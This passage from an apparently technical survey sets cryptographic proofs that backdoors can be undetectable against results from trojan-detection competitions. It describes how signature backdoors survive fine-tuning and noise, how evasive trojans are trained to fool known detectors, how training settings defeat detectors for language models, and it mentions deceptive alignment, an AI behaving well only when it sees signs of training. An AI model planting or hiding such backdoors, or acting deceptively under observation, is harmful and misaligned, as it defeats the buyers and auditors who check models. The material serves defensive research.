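The guarantee is useless against the triggers in the competitions. If each colour value runs from 0 to 1, a 20 × 20 pixel patch that turns black into white changes 1,200 values by 1 each, a change of length 35. A filter that shifts every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 0.1 makes a change of length 39. Even by the sharper estimate, the noise would need a standard deviation more than 100 times the full range from black to white to limit the patch's effect to a quarter of a point.

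Other ways of altering the input may still work against patches. In TrojAI, a team from Boston University blurred images because they expected triggers to consist of fine, sharp detail. Blurring could weaken a small polygon trigger, but it should leave a sepia filter largely intact.

A planter who knows *s* can design a backdoor that needs larger changes. Noise easily disables the basic signature backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that error-correcting codes can help it tolerate more noise. At worst, the noise needed to stop the backdoor would also make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

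Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues raise a different objection, that smoothing ensures nearby inputs get similar scores but not that the scores are right. Suppose a tax authority buys a model that flags suspicious returns, and the supplier wants it to clear a particular person. The supplier can make the model wrong on every input close to that person's return. The average score over noisy copies of the return is then wrong too, and the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

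### Fine-tuning

Buyers often train a delivered model further on their own data, but this does not necessarily remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any neural network can be rewritten as another of similar size, with one more layer, that computes the same function and that gradient descent never changes, whatever the buyer trains it to do. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the output would change if that weight moved slightly. The rewritten network has enough redundancy that no single weight affects the output, so every gradient is zero and the weights stay the same.

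This theorem is less damaging than it sounds. The proof uses units that jump between 0 and 1. Even without the redundancy, these units have zero gradient almost everywhere, so people don't normally train networks made of them. A buyer would also notice that the network wasn't learning.

The signature backdoor is a more realistic worry. The buyer's training data contains no valid signatures, so the verifier rejects every input during fine-tuning. If the verifier ends in a unit that outputs exactly zero whenever it rejects, the verifier's weights receive no gradient and the backdoor still works after fine-tuning. The rest of the network learns normally, so the buyer sees fine-tuning succeed.

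Fine-tuning is therefore not a reliable remedy, but the result covers only gradients that come from the network's outputs. Many training programs also shrink every weight a little at each step, which could eventually damage a verifier. A more thorough approach is to train a new network on the delivered model's answers to ordinary inputs. Those answers are the same as the honest classifier's, so the new network can't inherit a signature backdoor from them. This takes much more computation than fine-tuning, and a buyer who could easily do it might have been able to train the original model without the supplier.

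### Judging one input at a time

A buyer may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if she can recognise the inputs that activate it as they arrive. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study when this is possible. Their work, done at the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley, defines a game between an attacker and a defender, for a given class of functions that answer 0 or 1:

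1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function *f* from the class.
2. Chance draws one input *x*\* from that distribution. This input will activate the backdoor.
3. The attacker chooses another function *f*\* from the class. It must give a different answer from *f* at *x*\*, but may differ from *f* on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a fresh random input, or *f*\* with *x*\*. She sees the complete description of the function and must accept or reject the input.

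The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The input *x*\* must be chosen at random after the attacker has fixed *f*. Otherwise the attacker could make the clean and backdoored cases look exactly alike. For example, if each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 elsewhere, an attacker who knew *x*\* in advance could start with the function that outputs 1 on *x*\* and "plant" the backdoor by moving the 1 to another input.

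For a defender with unlimited computing time, whether defence succeeds depends on the class's VC dimension *V*, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The best possible confidence is about 1 minus a constant times *V*ε, so defence succeeds when ε is much smaller than 1/*V*. The defender learns a substitute function from a random sample of the delivered function's answers, uses it to predict the answer on the input she is checking, and repeats this with fresh samples. She rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the delivered function. Each sample has to be small enough that it probably misses the inputs whose answers the attacker changed.

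With the constants in the proof, if *V* = 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million, samples of about 200,000 answers let the defender win at least 98.5% of the time, apart from an error that she can make as small as she likes with more repetitions. The guarantee is much weaker for large neural networks because their VC dimension is generally at least comparable to their number of weights. With a billion weights, it would cover only backdoors that change far fewer than one input in a billion.

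With realistic limits on computing time, Christiano and colleagues find that some classes remain defendable and others do not:

| Class of functions | Unlimited defender | Efficient defender |
|---|---|---|
| Classes that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples | Yes, if ε is small enough | Yes, if ε is small enough |
| Decision trees of moderate size, with all inputs equally likely | Yes, if ε is small enough | Yes, in the time it takes to run one tree |
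| All circuits of moderate size | Yes, if ε is small enough | No, if one-way functions and program obfuscation exist |

The defence for decision trees relies on how the function reaches its answer. A decision tree asks a series of yes/no questions, and each question halves the share of inputs that reach a given endpoint. If a backdoor changes at most one input in 2^40, the depths of the endpoints that *x*\* reaches in the clean and backdoored trees must add up to at least 40 questions, so one of them is at least 20 deep. In a clean tree with 1,000 endpoints, at most about one random input in 1,000 goes that deep. The defender can therefore reject any input that takes 20 or more questions, without running the tree on any other input.

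For circuits, the attacker starts with an obfuscated function whose outputs look random, changes its answer on the one input *x*\*, and obfuscates the result. No efficient defender can then do noticeably better than guessing, although one with unlimited computation would almost always win. Run-time detection therefore faces the same obstacle as inspecting the weights, at least for function classes rich enough to allow obfuscation.

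The positive results don't apply directly to the loan company's backdoor, because *x*\* in the game is a randomly chosen ordinary input, and a signed loan application would practically never turn up in an ordinary sample. But a bank that had found an unobfuscated verifier in the weights could easily run each application through it and refuse any that passed, even if the bank couldn't feasibly produce a passing application itself.

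Christiano and colleagues are interested in deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and to behave differently otherwise. They consider defences that learn a substitute function unsatisfying for this problem, because a similar learning process may have produced the deception. They have more hope for defences like the one for decision trees, but few such defences exist.

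### Replacing the model's answers

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee. Their method uses the suspect model to produce answers that are nearly independent of anything the planter did. It builds on an older technique for correcting unreliable programs. For example, a program for addition modulo a fixed number might be wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the technique picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results. Each of the three steps has about a 15% chance of error, so the answer is right more than half the time, and a majority vote over many choices of *u* is almost always right. The technique never uses the program's answer to the original pair, so an error there doesn't matter.

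The formal guarantee compares the repaired model with models from an ideal clean source, such as the defender's own honest training procedure. The defender defines this source without reference to the suspect model. If the suspect model is accurate enough on average, the repaired model is also accurate and behaves almost exactly like one from the ideal source. The guarantee holds however the trojan was planted, even if it is white-box undetectable, because the defender only queries the suspect model and never tries to decide whether it contains a trojan.

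Suppose the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs, and the defender wants the answer at a point *x*\* that the planter may have corrupted. She draws two random points on a straight line through *x*\*, so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input. The model is probably right at both, so she extends the line through its outputs back to *x*\*. If the points lie at distances 4 and 5 on the same side of *x*\* and the model outputs 10 and 12, her estimate at *x*\* is 2. She repeats this with new pairs of points and takes the median estimate, which protects her against the occasional corrupted point.

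Extending the line magnifies small errors. If the model answers 10.1 and 11.9 instead, the result is 2.9, so errors of 0.1 grow to 0.9. With *n* input coordinates, random points tend to lie far from *x*\*, and errors can grow by a factor of order *n*. For 100 coordinates, the basic theorem guarantees an answer within 0.1 only if the model is accurate to within 0.00005 on most inputs. An improved version reduces this growth, but it needs some fresh labelled data and assumes that the noise in the true labels is harmless.

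A second method produces a whole clean model. It applies to yes/no functions, such as small decision trees, that combine a few strong parity patterns. A parity pattern records whether a particular group of input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The defender queries the suspect model only to find the strong patterns, then estimates their weights from her own labelled data. Strong patterns can be found in any accurate model, so the planter has almost no influence on the result. For some of these functions, repairing a model this way is much faster than any known method of learning one from scratch.

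The guarantee requires the suspect model to be accurate, which the defender can check on a modest random sample. It also requires the true relationship between inputs and outputs to be close to a linear function, a low-degree polynomial or a combination of strong patterns, which she usually has to take on trust. Finally, the theorems require the inputs to be evenly spread over a known region. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that secure mitigation is impossible without some assumption about the distribution, and they describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on real models. It currently works best on problems so simple that few people would outsource them, and no comparable method exists for recognising road signs.

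### TrojAI's mitigation rounds

TrojAI's teams worked with realistic models and gave up on guarantees. Some methods rejected suspicious inputs, some cleaned the inputs, and others changed the model. Reese and colleagues scored them by fidelity, which combines the reduction in the attack success rate (ASR) with the accuracy that the model retains:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after)/(ASR before) × (accuracy after)/(accuracy before)

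If a method cuts a trojan's success rate from 95% to 19% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, the method's fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a clean model, the first factor is set to 1, so fidelity is the fraction of accuracy retained. For language models, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, replaces accuracy.

SRI tested three methods on the image-classification round of June 2024:

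| Method | Trojan success rate afterwards | Accuracy, trojaned models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing some of the weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting internal activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

Reese and colleagues give the last score as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. The lower figure is probably right, because giving trojaned and clean models equal weight in the average, and assuming that the trojans almost always worked beforehand, reproduces it and both of the other scores. By the same calculation, a method that did nothing would score 0 on every trojaned model and 1 on every clean one, for an average of 0.5. Removing weights scored 0.52, so it was hardly better than leaving the models alone.

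SRI's two better methods use a network that compares the model's activations on an incoming image with its activations on 300 reference images. SRI trained this network on 288 labelled models from an earlier round, half of them trojaned, with up to 20 triggered images for each trojaned model. Few buyers would have similar training data. The method also depends on suitable reference images. In a separate test on models from the earlier round, the trojans' success rate was 18% after correction with suitable images and 29% with images from a different source.

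Other teams changed the weights. SEAM first retrains the model on random labels, so that it forgets both its normal task and the trojan, and then trains it on the normal task again with a small clean data set. Reese and colleagues report that SEAM did better than earlier defences on image and text tasks. But it relies on gradient descent to make the model forget, so a signature verifier that receives no gradient should survive. For language models, SRI built Tele-LoRA, which predicts a small correction to the weights from the model's activations on harmless sentences. It is trained on models with known trojans, so it too may depend on the attack resembling those it was trained on.

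Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a trojan completely without harming the model remains an unsolved problem. Fidelity can't show whether a method has succeeded, because it covers only the triggers that the organisers planted and know how to test. A buyer who applies one of these methods will probably have a safer model, but she can't rule out that another trigger still works.

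## Which competition failures the proofs explain

Cryptographers have proved that detectors must sometimes fail, but this does not by itself establish why detectors failed in all three competitions. Maloyan and colleagues come close to attributing the failures to such limits when they discuss why nobody recovered the planted triggers in 2023. They speculate that a planter could make trojans in language models provably undiscoverable, and suggest that the organisers may have set an easier problem than they could have.

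### Three conditions

Neither the competition papers nor the proofs offer a way to decide whether a theorem accounts for a particular failure. The following test is not an established criterion but an inference from how the theorems are built. A proof explains a failure only if:

- **The models match.** The planted models come from the distribution in the theorem. A theorem about networks with a secret direction in a random first layer implies nothing about a network that someone trained on stop signs with stickers.
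- **The task matches.** The auditor tried to do what the theorem rules out, with no more information than the theorem allows.
- **Success would have broken the hardness assumption.** A successful auditor would have forged a signature, for example, or solved a lattice problem that researchers consider infeasible.

The hardness condition is needed because the theorems are asymptotic. The random-feature models that Collins and colleagues built are the type the proof covers, as is the task of telling them from clean models. But a key that changes ten coordinates relies on a ten-dimensional problem, which is probably easy to solve, so the proof would not explain an auditor's failure to detect those models.

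Some failures would pass the test. For example, Ngo and colleagues attached a verifier for a standard signature scheme to an image classifier. An auditor who searched for an image with a valid signature and found none would have failed for exactly the reason in the proof. If a failure does not pass the test, the trojans may still have been impossible to detect, but no existing proof shows that they were.

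### The distance between two tasks

Researchers at Indiana University Bloomington, one of the TrojAI teams, explain detectability with statistics alone. Their account, in the final report by Reese and colleagues, compares two tasks. The normal task is the distribution of inputs and outputs that a clean model learns. The backdoor task gives extra weight to triggered inputs and pairs them with the planter's outputs. The team argues that a trojan is easier to detect when the total variation distance *d* between the two tasks is larger. Four quantities control *d*:

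- *p* is the share of ordinary inputs on which adding the trigger activates the trojan.
- β is the weight of triggered inputs in the backdoor task, relative to the weight of their untriggered originals in the normal task.
- κ is how many times more common the originals are than the triggered versions in normal data.
- Δ is how much the outputs for triggered inputs differ between the tasks, from 0 to 1.

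If κβ is at least 1, then

(β/*Z* − (1 − Δ)/κ) · *p* ≤ *d* ≤ (β/*Z*) · *p*

where *Z* = 1 − *p*/κ + β*p* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose β is 0.1 and triggered inputs practically never occur in normal data, so κ is huge and the two bounds coincide. A trigger that works on 90% of inputs gives a distance of about 0.083. A trigger that works on only one of ten equally common classes gives about 0.010, so the backdoor task is roughly eight times closer to the normal one. This fits the difficulty detectors had with conditional triggers.

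Real trojans are less precise than this. A trojaned model often responds to slightly altered triggers, which raises *p*, and it may change its answers on some inputs without a trigger, which raises β. The evasive training in the 2022 challenge counteracted both effects. Di Tang, who had the best evasive score, was a member of the Indiana team.

The theory helps to compare ways of planting a trojan, but the distance *d* does not limit what an auditor can achieve. However small *d* is, a single query can reveal the trojan if she happens to try the trigger. The theory also assumes that the planter trains the model on triggered inputs. A planter who attaches a signature verifier doesn't need this training, so his model may carry no trace of it.

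### No detector for every planter

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that, for realistic data, no detector can cope with every kind of poisoning, even with unlimited computing power. Their proof uses no cryptography or unproven assumptions.

In their setting, the planter replaces a share of the *N* training examples with examples from a different distribution, and someone then trains a model in the standard way. The auditor receives the model and some fresh clean examples, and has to decide whether the training data was poisoned. Poisoned and clean cases are equally likely, so guessing gives an error rate of one half. A detector achieves error α only if its error rate is at most α for every permitted pair of clean and poisoned distributions. The permitted pairs are those with a total variation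 distance of at least 1 − η. Let *K* be the number of possible training examples and *L* = log(1/(2α)). Then a detector with error α can exist only if

*N* ≥ −*L*/2 + √(*L*²/4 + (η*K* − 1)*L*)

The bound holds even if the auditor sees the training data and knows the clean distribution exactly, but it does not apply if she also knows the distribution of the planter's examples.

A simple case shows how much that knowledge matters. Suppose all possible examples are equally likely in clean data, and the planter draws his from a secret, randomly chosen thousandth of them. Each of his examples looks ordinary on its own. An auditor who doesn't know the secret set can only look for examples that repeat too often, and she will see hardly any repeats until *N* is near the square root of the set's size. An auditor who knows the set only has to count the examples that belong to it. If the planter has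 poisoned 10% of 1,000 examples, she will find about 101, compared with about one in clean data.

Pichler and colleagues calculate the bound for several standard data sets, with an error of 10% and distributions at least 0.999 apart. A universal detector would need a training set of at least about ten examples for Iris, a small table of flower measurements. It would need about a billion for the census records in Adult, and 10^942 for the handwritten digits in MNIST.

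The image figures are less alarming than they look because they count every possible grid of pixels, most of which are noise, and a detector has to work for every clean distribution over those grids, including ones no camera would produce. The definition also doesn't require the poisoned examples to produce a working trojan. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can succeed in particular settings, but conclude that a detector has to rely on specific assumptions about the planter or the data. In their view, much published work makes no such assumptions, so its methods must fail in many untested cases.

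Pichler and colleagues show that for every detector there is some planter who defeats it, but the planter may be different for each detector. In the cryptographic setting, Goldwasser and colleagues describe a single planter who defeats every efficient detector.

Pichler and colleagues also give an example in which the planter knows the detector. The data are points in a plane, each with one of two labels. The detector projects the points onto a fixed direction and checks whether the results follow the expected distribution. The planter swaps the labels of half the 150 points and shifts those points so that the distribution along that direction stays the same. The poisoned data passed the check (p = 0.24) but moved the classifier's decision boundary. The evasive entrants of 2022 similarly shaped their networks to pass tests they knew about.

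### Ordinary training settings

A planter may not need to study the detector at all. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) changed only how intensively a model learned from poisoned data. They planted trojans in RoBERTa-base, a small language model, for two tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews and recognising hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They trained the models in three ways:

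| Training | Poisoned examples | Learning rate | When training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the trojan works 70% of the time |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the trojan works 70% of the time |

The models' average accuracy on clean text was 91–95% in every setting, and the trojans worked at least 74% of the time on average. The researchers then ran two inversion methods, PICCOLO and DBS, and a weight-analysis classifier based on a winning entry from the 2022 challenge. PICCOLO had previously detected 81% of trojaned models from a TrojAI round, while DBS and the classifier had each detected 69%.

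Compared with moderate training, both aggressive and conservative training made trojans harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector. On hate speech, changing the training settings could reduce the weight-analysis classifier's detection rate from 100% to 0%. Even with moderate training, PICCOLO caught almost none of the trojans in the sentiment models.

Yan and colleagues traced the failures to different causes. Conservative training stops as soon as the trojan works, so even the true trigger produces the target label with little confidence. In one case, the model's loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. An inversion method could therefore reach the true trigger and still fail to identify it. Aggressive training makes the model respond so narrowly to the trigger that nearby inputs provide no gradient for the search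 to follow. It also moves the weights far from those of the models that the weight-analysis classifier was trained on.

None of this makes the trojans undetectable in the cryptographic sense. An auditor could search for a rare-word trigger without gradients by trying every word in the vocabulary. Aggressively trained models also differ more from clean ones than moderately trained models do, so a classifier trained on some of them would probably catch others. Yan and colleagues suggest adding such models to the training set but did not test this. They also counted only how many trojaned models each detector flagged at its usual threshold, and a detector that flags none of them may still rank them as more suspicious than clean ones.

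TrojAI's evaluators found a similar weakness. According to Reese and colleagues, many detectors worked on new architectures and data sets but were extremely sensitive to learning rates, the number of passes through the data and the characteristics of the trigger.

The evaluators also tested detectors on models that they had left out of two rounds because the trojans did not work reliably enough. In the question-answering round of August 2023, the weaker trojans made little difference to detection. Most of them scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a measure where the round had required more than 0.75, but the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05. In the language-model round of April 2024, the evaluators took four detectors with perfect scores and ran them on 12 models with less reliable trojans. The results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. Methods that look for memorised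 text would probably do worse if the model has memorised its planted response less thoroughly, but the evaluators did not test that explanation.

Another experiment on models from the April 2024 round used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether the trojan is active. The probes' average AUC was 0.998 when the organisers had trained the planted response to follow the trigger immediately, and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the text. Learning rate and training length had little effect here, so which settings help a planter avoid detection depends on the detector. A buyer could not use these probes to find an unknown trojan, because training them requires inputs that contain the trigger.

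### The failures one by one

These accounts could explain most of the competition failures instead of the proofs. The table shows which of the three conditions each failure meets.

| Failure | Closest theorem | Unmet condition | Better-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis weakens on large models | Random-feature backdoor | Models: organisers poisoned data, and training changed the layers | Spare capacity, varied architectures and too few labelled models |
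| Inversion misses colour filters and conditional triggers | Signature backdoor | Models and hardness: finding a filter forges nothing | Searches that assume a small patch, and many pairs of classes to try |
| Evasive trojans fool the 2022 detectors | Black-box undetectability of the signature backdoor | Models and task: three known detectors, not every efficient one | Training against those detectors |
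| Recall stays near chance while REASR is almost perfect | Signature backdoor | All three: many triggering inputs were easy to find | Many strings work, and searches have no way to recognise the planted ones |
| Natural trojans cause false alarms | No inspection can certify that a delivered model is robust | Models and task: nobody planted anything, and the auditor found too much | Clean models have real weaknesses |
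| Mitigation leaves some trojans working | Backdoors that survive gradient descent | Models and task: ordinary weights, and methods other than gradient descent | Dependence on reference data and known triggers |
| New training settings defeat detectors | No universal detector | Task: detectors faced new settings, not every possible distribution | Detectors tuned to the usual settings |

In weight analysis, ICSI found that larger models hid trojans better. The random-feature theorem does not predict this trend, because a larger hidden layer in the random-feature backdoor gives the auditor more samples from the secret distribution, which can only help her.

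The object-detection round of February 2023 shows that one kind of analysis can miss trojans that another detects. SRI examined how the weights would change in response to inputs with candidate triggers, and scored an AUC of 0.51. SRI suspected that the candidates might not have activated the trojans, or that the triggers were too varied to produce a consistent signal. When SRI instead counted which classes the models confused on such inputs, the AUC rose to 0.76. Purdue's inversion method reached 0.93 in the same round, which requires an advantage of at least 0.62 at some threshold. An advantage that large means the planting methods were not undetectable, regardless of how other detectors performed.

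Whether trigger inversion fails also depends on what the search assumes. In a 2024 competition on interpreting image classifiers, entrants tried to reconstruct 16 triggers from one network so that people could recognise them. One TrojAI evaluation team entered FEUD, a method it had designed mainly for patches. A hundred survey participants chose each trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

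| Type of trigger | How often the trojan worked | How often people recognised FEUD's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Four patches | 92–98% | 17–92% |
| Four changes of style, such as a wood-grain texture | 82–100% | 5–27% |
| Four objects, such as a fork | 31–43% | 3–88% |

The style triggers worked about as well as the patches, but people rarely recognised them. Three of the four object triggers worked less than half the time, yet at least 76% of participants recognised each one. Recovery therefore depended more on whether the trigger suited the method than on how strong the trojan was. Most other entrants also did poorly on style triggers. Searching for a filter is feasible in principle, because a filter that mixes the three colour channels and shifts each one has only 12 numbers to find. Conditional triggers can raise the number of searches from 20 to 380, but this makes a scan only 19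 times longer, while a hardness assumption concerns work that grows faster than any polynomial.

The black-box theorem is the closest match for the evasive trojans, because the three detectors in that track used only the networks' outputs. But a finite set of tests cannot rule out an efficient auditor that detects the trojans by querying the networks, and nobody has proved that detecting them is at least as hard as a known hard problem. Auditors who have the weights can detect these trojans, since two entries in the final round did so almost perfectly.

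Goldwasser and colleagues show that an auditor can miss a backdoor that makes every input vulnerable. TrojAI detectors made the opposite error with natural trojans, flagging models that nobody had tampered with. Reese and colleagues report that these false alarms sometimes correlated with how much the organisers had trained the clean models to resist adversarial examples, which suggests that the detectors were responding to real differences in robustness.

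The theorem about gradient descent does not explain the failures in mitigation. It covers networks that someone has rewritten so that no weight receives a gradient. TrojAI's organisers did not do this, and SRI's best method corrected activations without retraining the model. The method's remaining errors depended on the reference images. Trojans worked 18% of the time when the images were clean and 26% when five of the 300 contained triggers, or 20% if SRI had prepared the method for such contamination. Better reference data would not have helped so much if the obstacle were an infeasible problem.

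### What entrants found in 2023

The models in the 2023 challenge behaved in nearly the opposite way to a model with a signature backdoor. The challenge at first looks like the best case for a cryptographic explanation, because entrants could not identify the planted triggers even with the weights, the original models and the target texts.

No efficient search will find an input that activates a signature backdoor. Entrants in the 2023 competition, however, could make the models produce almost any of the target texts. Maloyan and colleagues report that even simple evolutionary algorithms, which change a string at random and keep the improvements, could do this without access to the weights. The rules limited such methods to two days on a single data-centre processor.

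Those strings alone don't prove that entrants had activated the planted trojans, since searches can also find strings that make clean models produce chosen text. Stronger evidence is that Straznickas and colleagues sometimes needed only one to three steps to get from the known trigger for one target to a working string for another. A signature backdoor is non-replicable, so examples of triggered inputs would not have helped them in this way. The search could also usually move from a planted trigger to a nearby string that produced the target more reliably, whereas a nearly correct signature does not guide a search towards a valid one.

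Low recall is a different problem from failing to find a working input. Suppose 300,000 strings produce a target and the organisers planted ten of them. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power, who could list all 300,000, would need a way to tell which ten were planted. If she submitted 20 at random, she would include a planted one less than once in a thousand attempts. She could fail this way even if every signature scheme were easy to break. In practice she would have clues, such as how natural a string sounds, so better methods might still raise recall.

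Maloyan and colleagues are right that a more determined attacker might have built models in which entrants could find nothing. But the organisers did not build such models, so this possibility does not explain the competition scores.

### Why high scores do not refute the proofs

The reverse mistake is to treat the best competition results as evidence against the theorems. Goldwasser and colleagues encourage this reading by summarising their findings as "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard cryptographic assumptions. Taken literally, that summary is hard to reconcile with a detection AUC of 0.99 on PDF malware classifiers.

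The theorems establish only that, for certain training procedures, a planter has at least one method that no efficient auditor can detect. An AUC of 0.99 requires an advantage (true positive rate minus false positive rate) of at least 0.86 at some threshold, so the method TrojAI's organisers used to poison those classifiers is detectable. That score is not evidence about backdoors planted by drawing first-layer weights from Gaussian pancakes.

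An efficient detector would threaten the random-feature theorem only if it kept a noticeable advantage on random-feature models as the key grew to cover more coordinates. Such a detector would also solve CLWE. No competition has included random-feature models, so even a perfect score in every round would not be evidence against the theorem.

### What the proofs do explain

The proofs explain why a detector's good competition record cannot certify a model from a supplier who can choose how to plant a trojan. Suppose a detector catches 95% of trojans from known trigger families and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. A buyer runs it on 1,000 models, of which 100 contain trojans. If all 100 come from the known families, about 860 models pass, and five of those, or 0.6%, are trojaned. If half of the 100 instead contain undetectable backdoors, the detector flags those at the same 5% rate as clean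 models. About 905 models then pass, and about 50 of them, or 5.5%, are trojaned. The detector's competition score is the same in both cases, so the buyer can't use it to tell which case she is in.

This argument involves some extrapolation for ordinary deep networks, because no theorem yet shows that a planter can make a practical trojaned classifier look like one from ordinary training. But Pichler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for data poisoning without using cryptography, and experiments by Yan and colleagues show that even a planter with no special knowledge can sometimes defeat detectors that did well on a benchmark. A supplier who wants to hide a trojan also has good reason to look beyond the known settings.

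The proofs and some of the failures may also both depend on trojaned networks resembling clean ones. Yan and colleagues note that most work on evasive trojans adds a penalty during training that keeps the trojaned network close to a clean one. The penalty covers certain measurements, such as the network's outputs, while a proof of undetectability covers every measurement an efficient auditor could make. MNTD did no better than guessing on the best evasive entries of 2022, even after training on networks from the same submission, so those entries did resemble clean networks in the outputs it examined.

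Not all the failures occurred because trojaned models resembled clean ones. Aggressive training defeated a weight-analysis classifier by making trojaned models less like clean ones, in a way that was absent from the classifier's training data. Training the classifier on some of those models should fix much of the problem, but more examples would not help against an undetectable backdoor.
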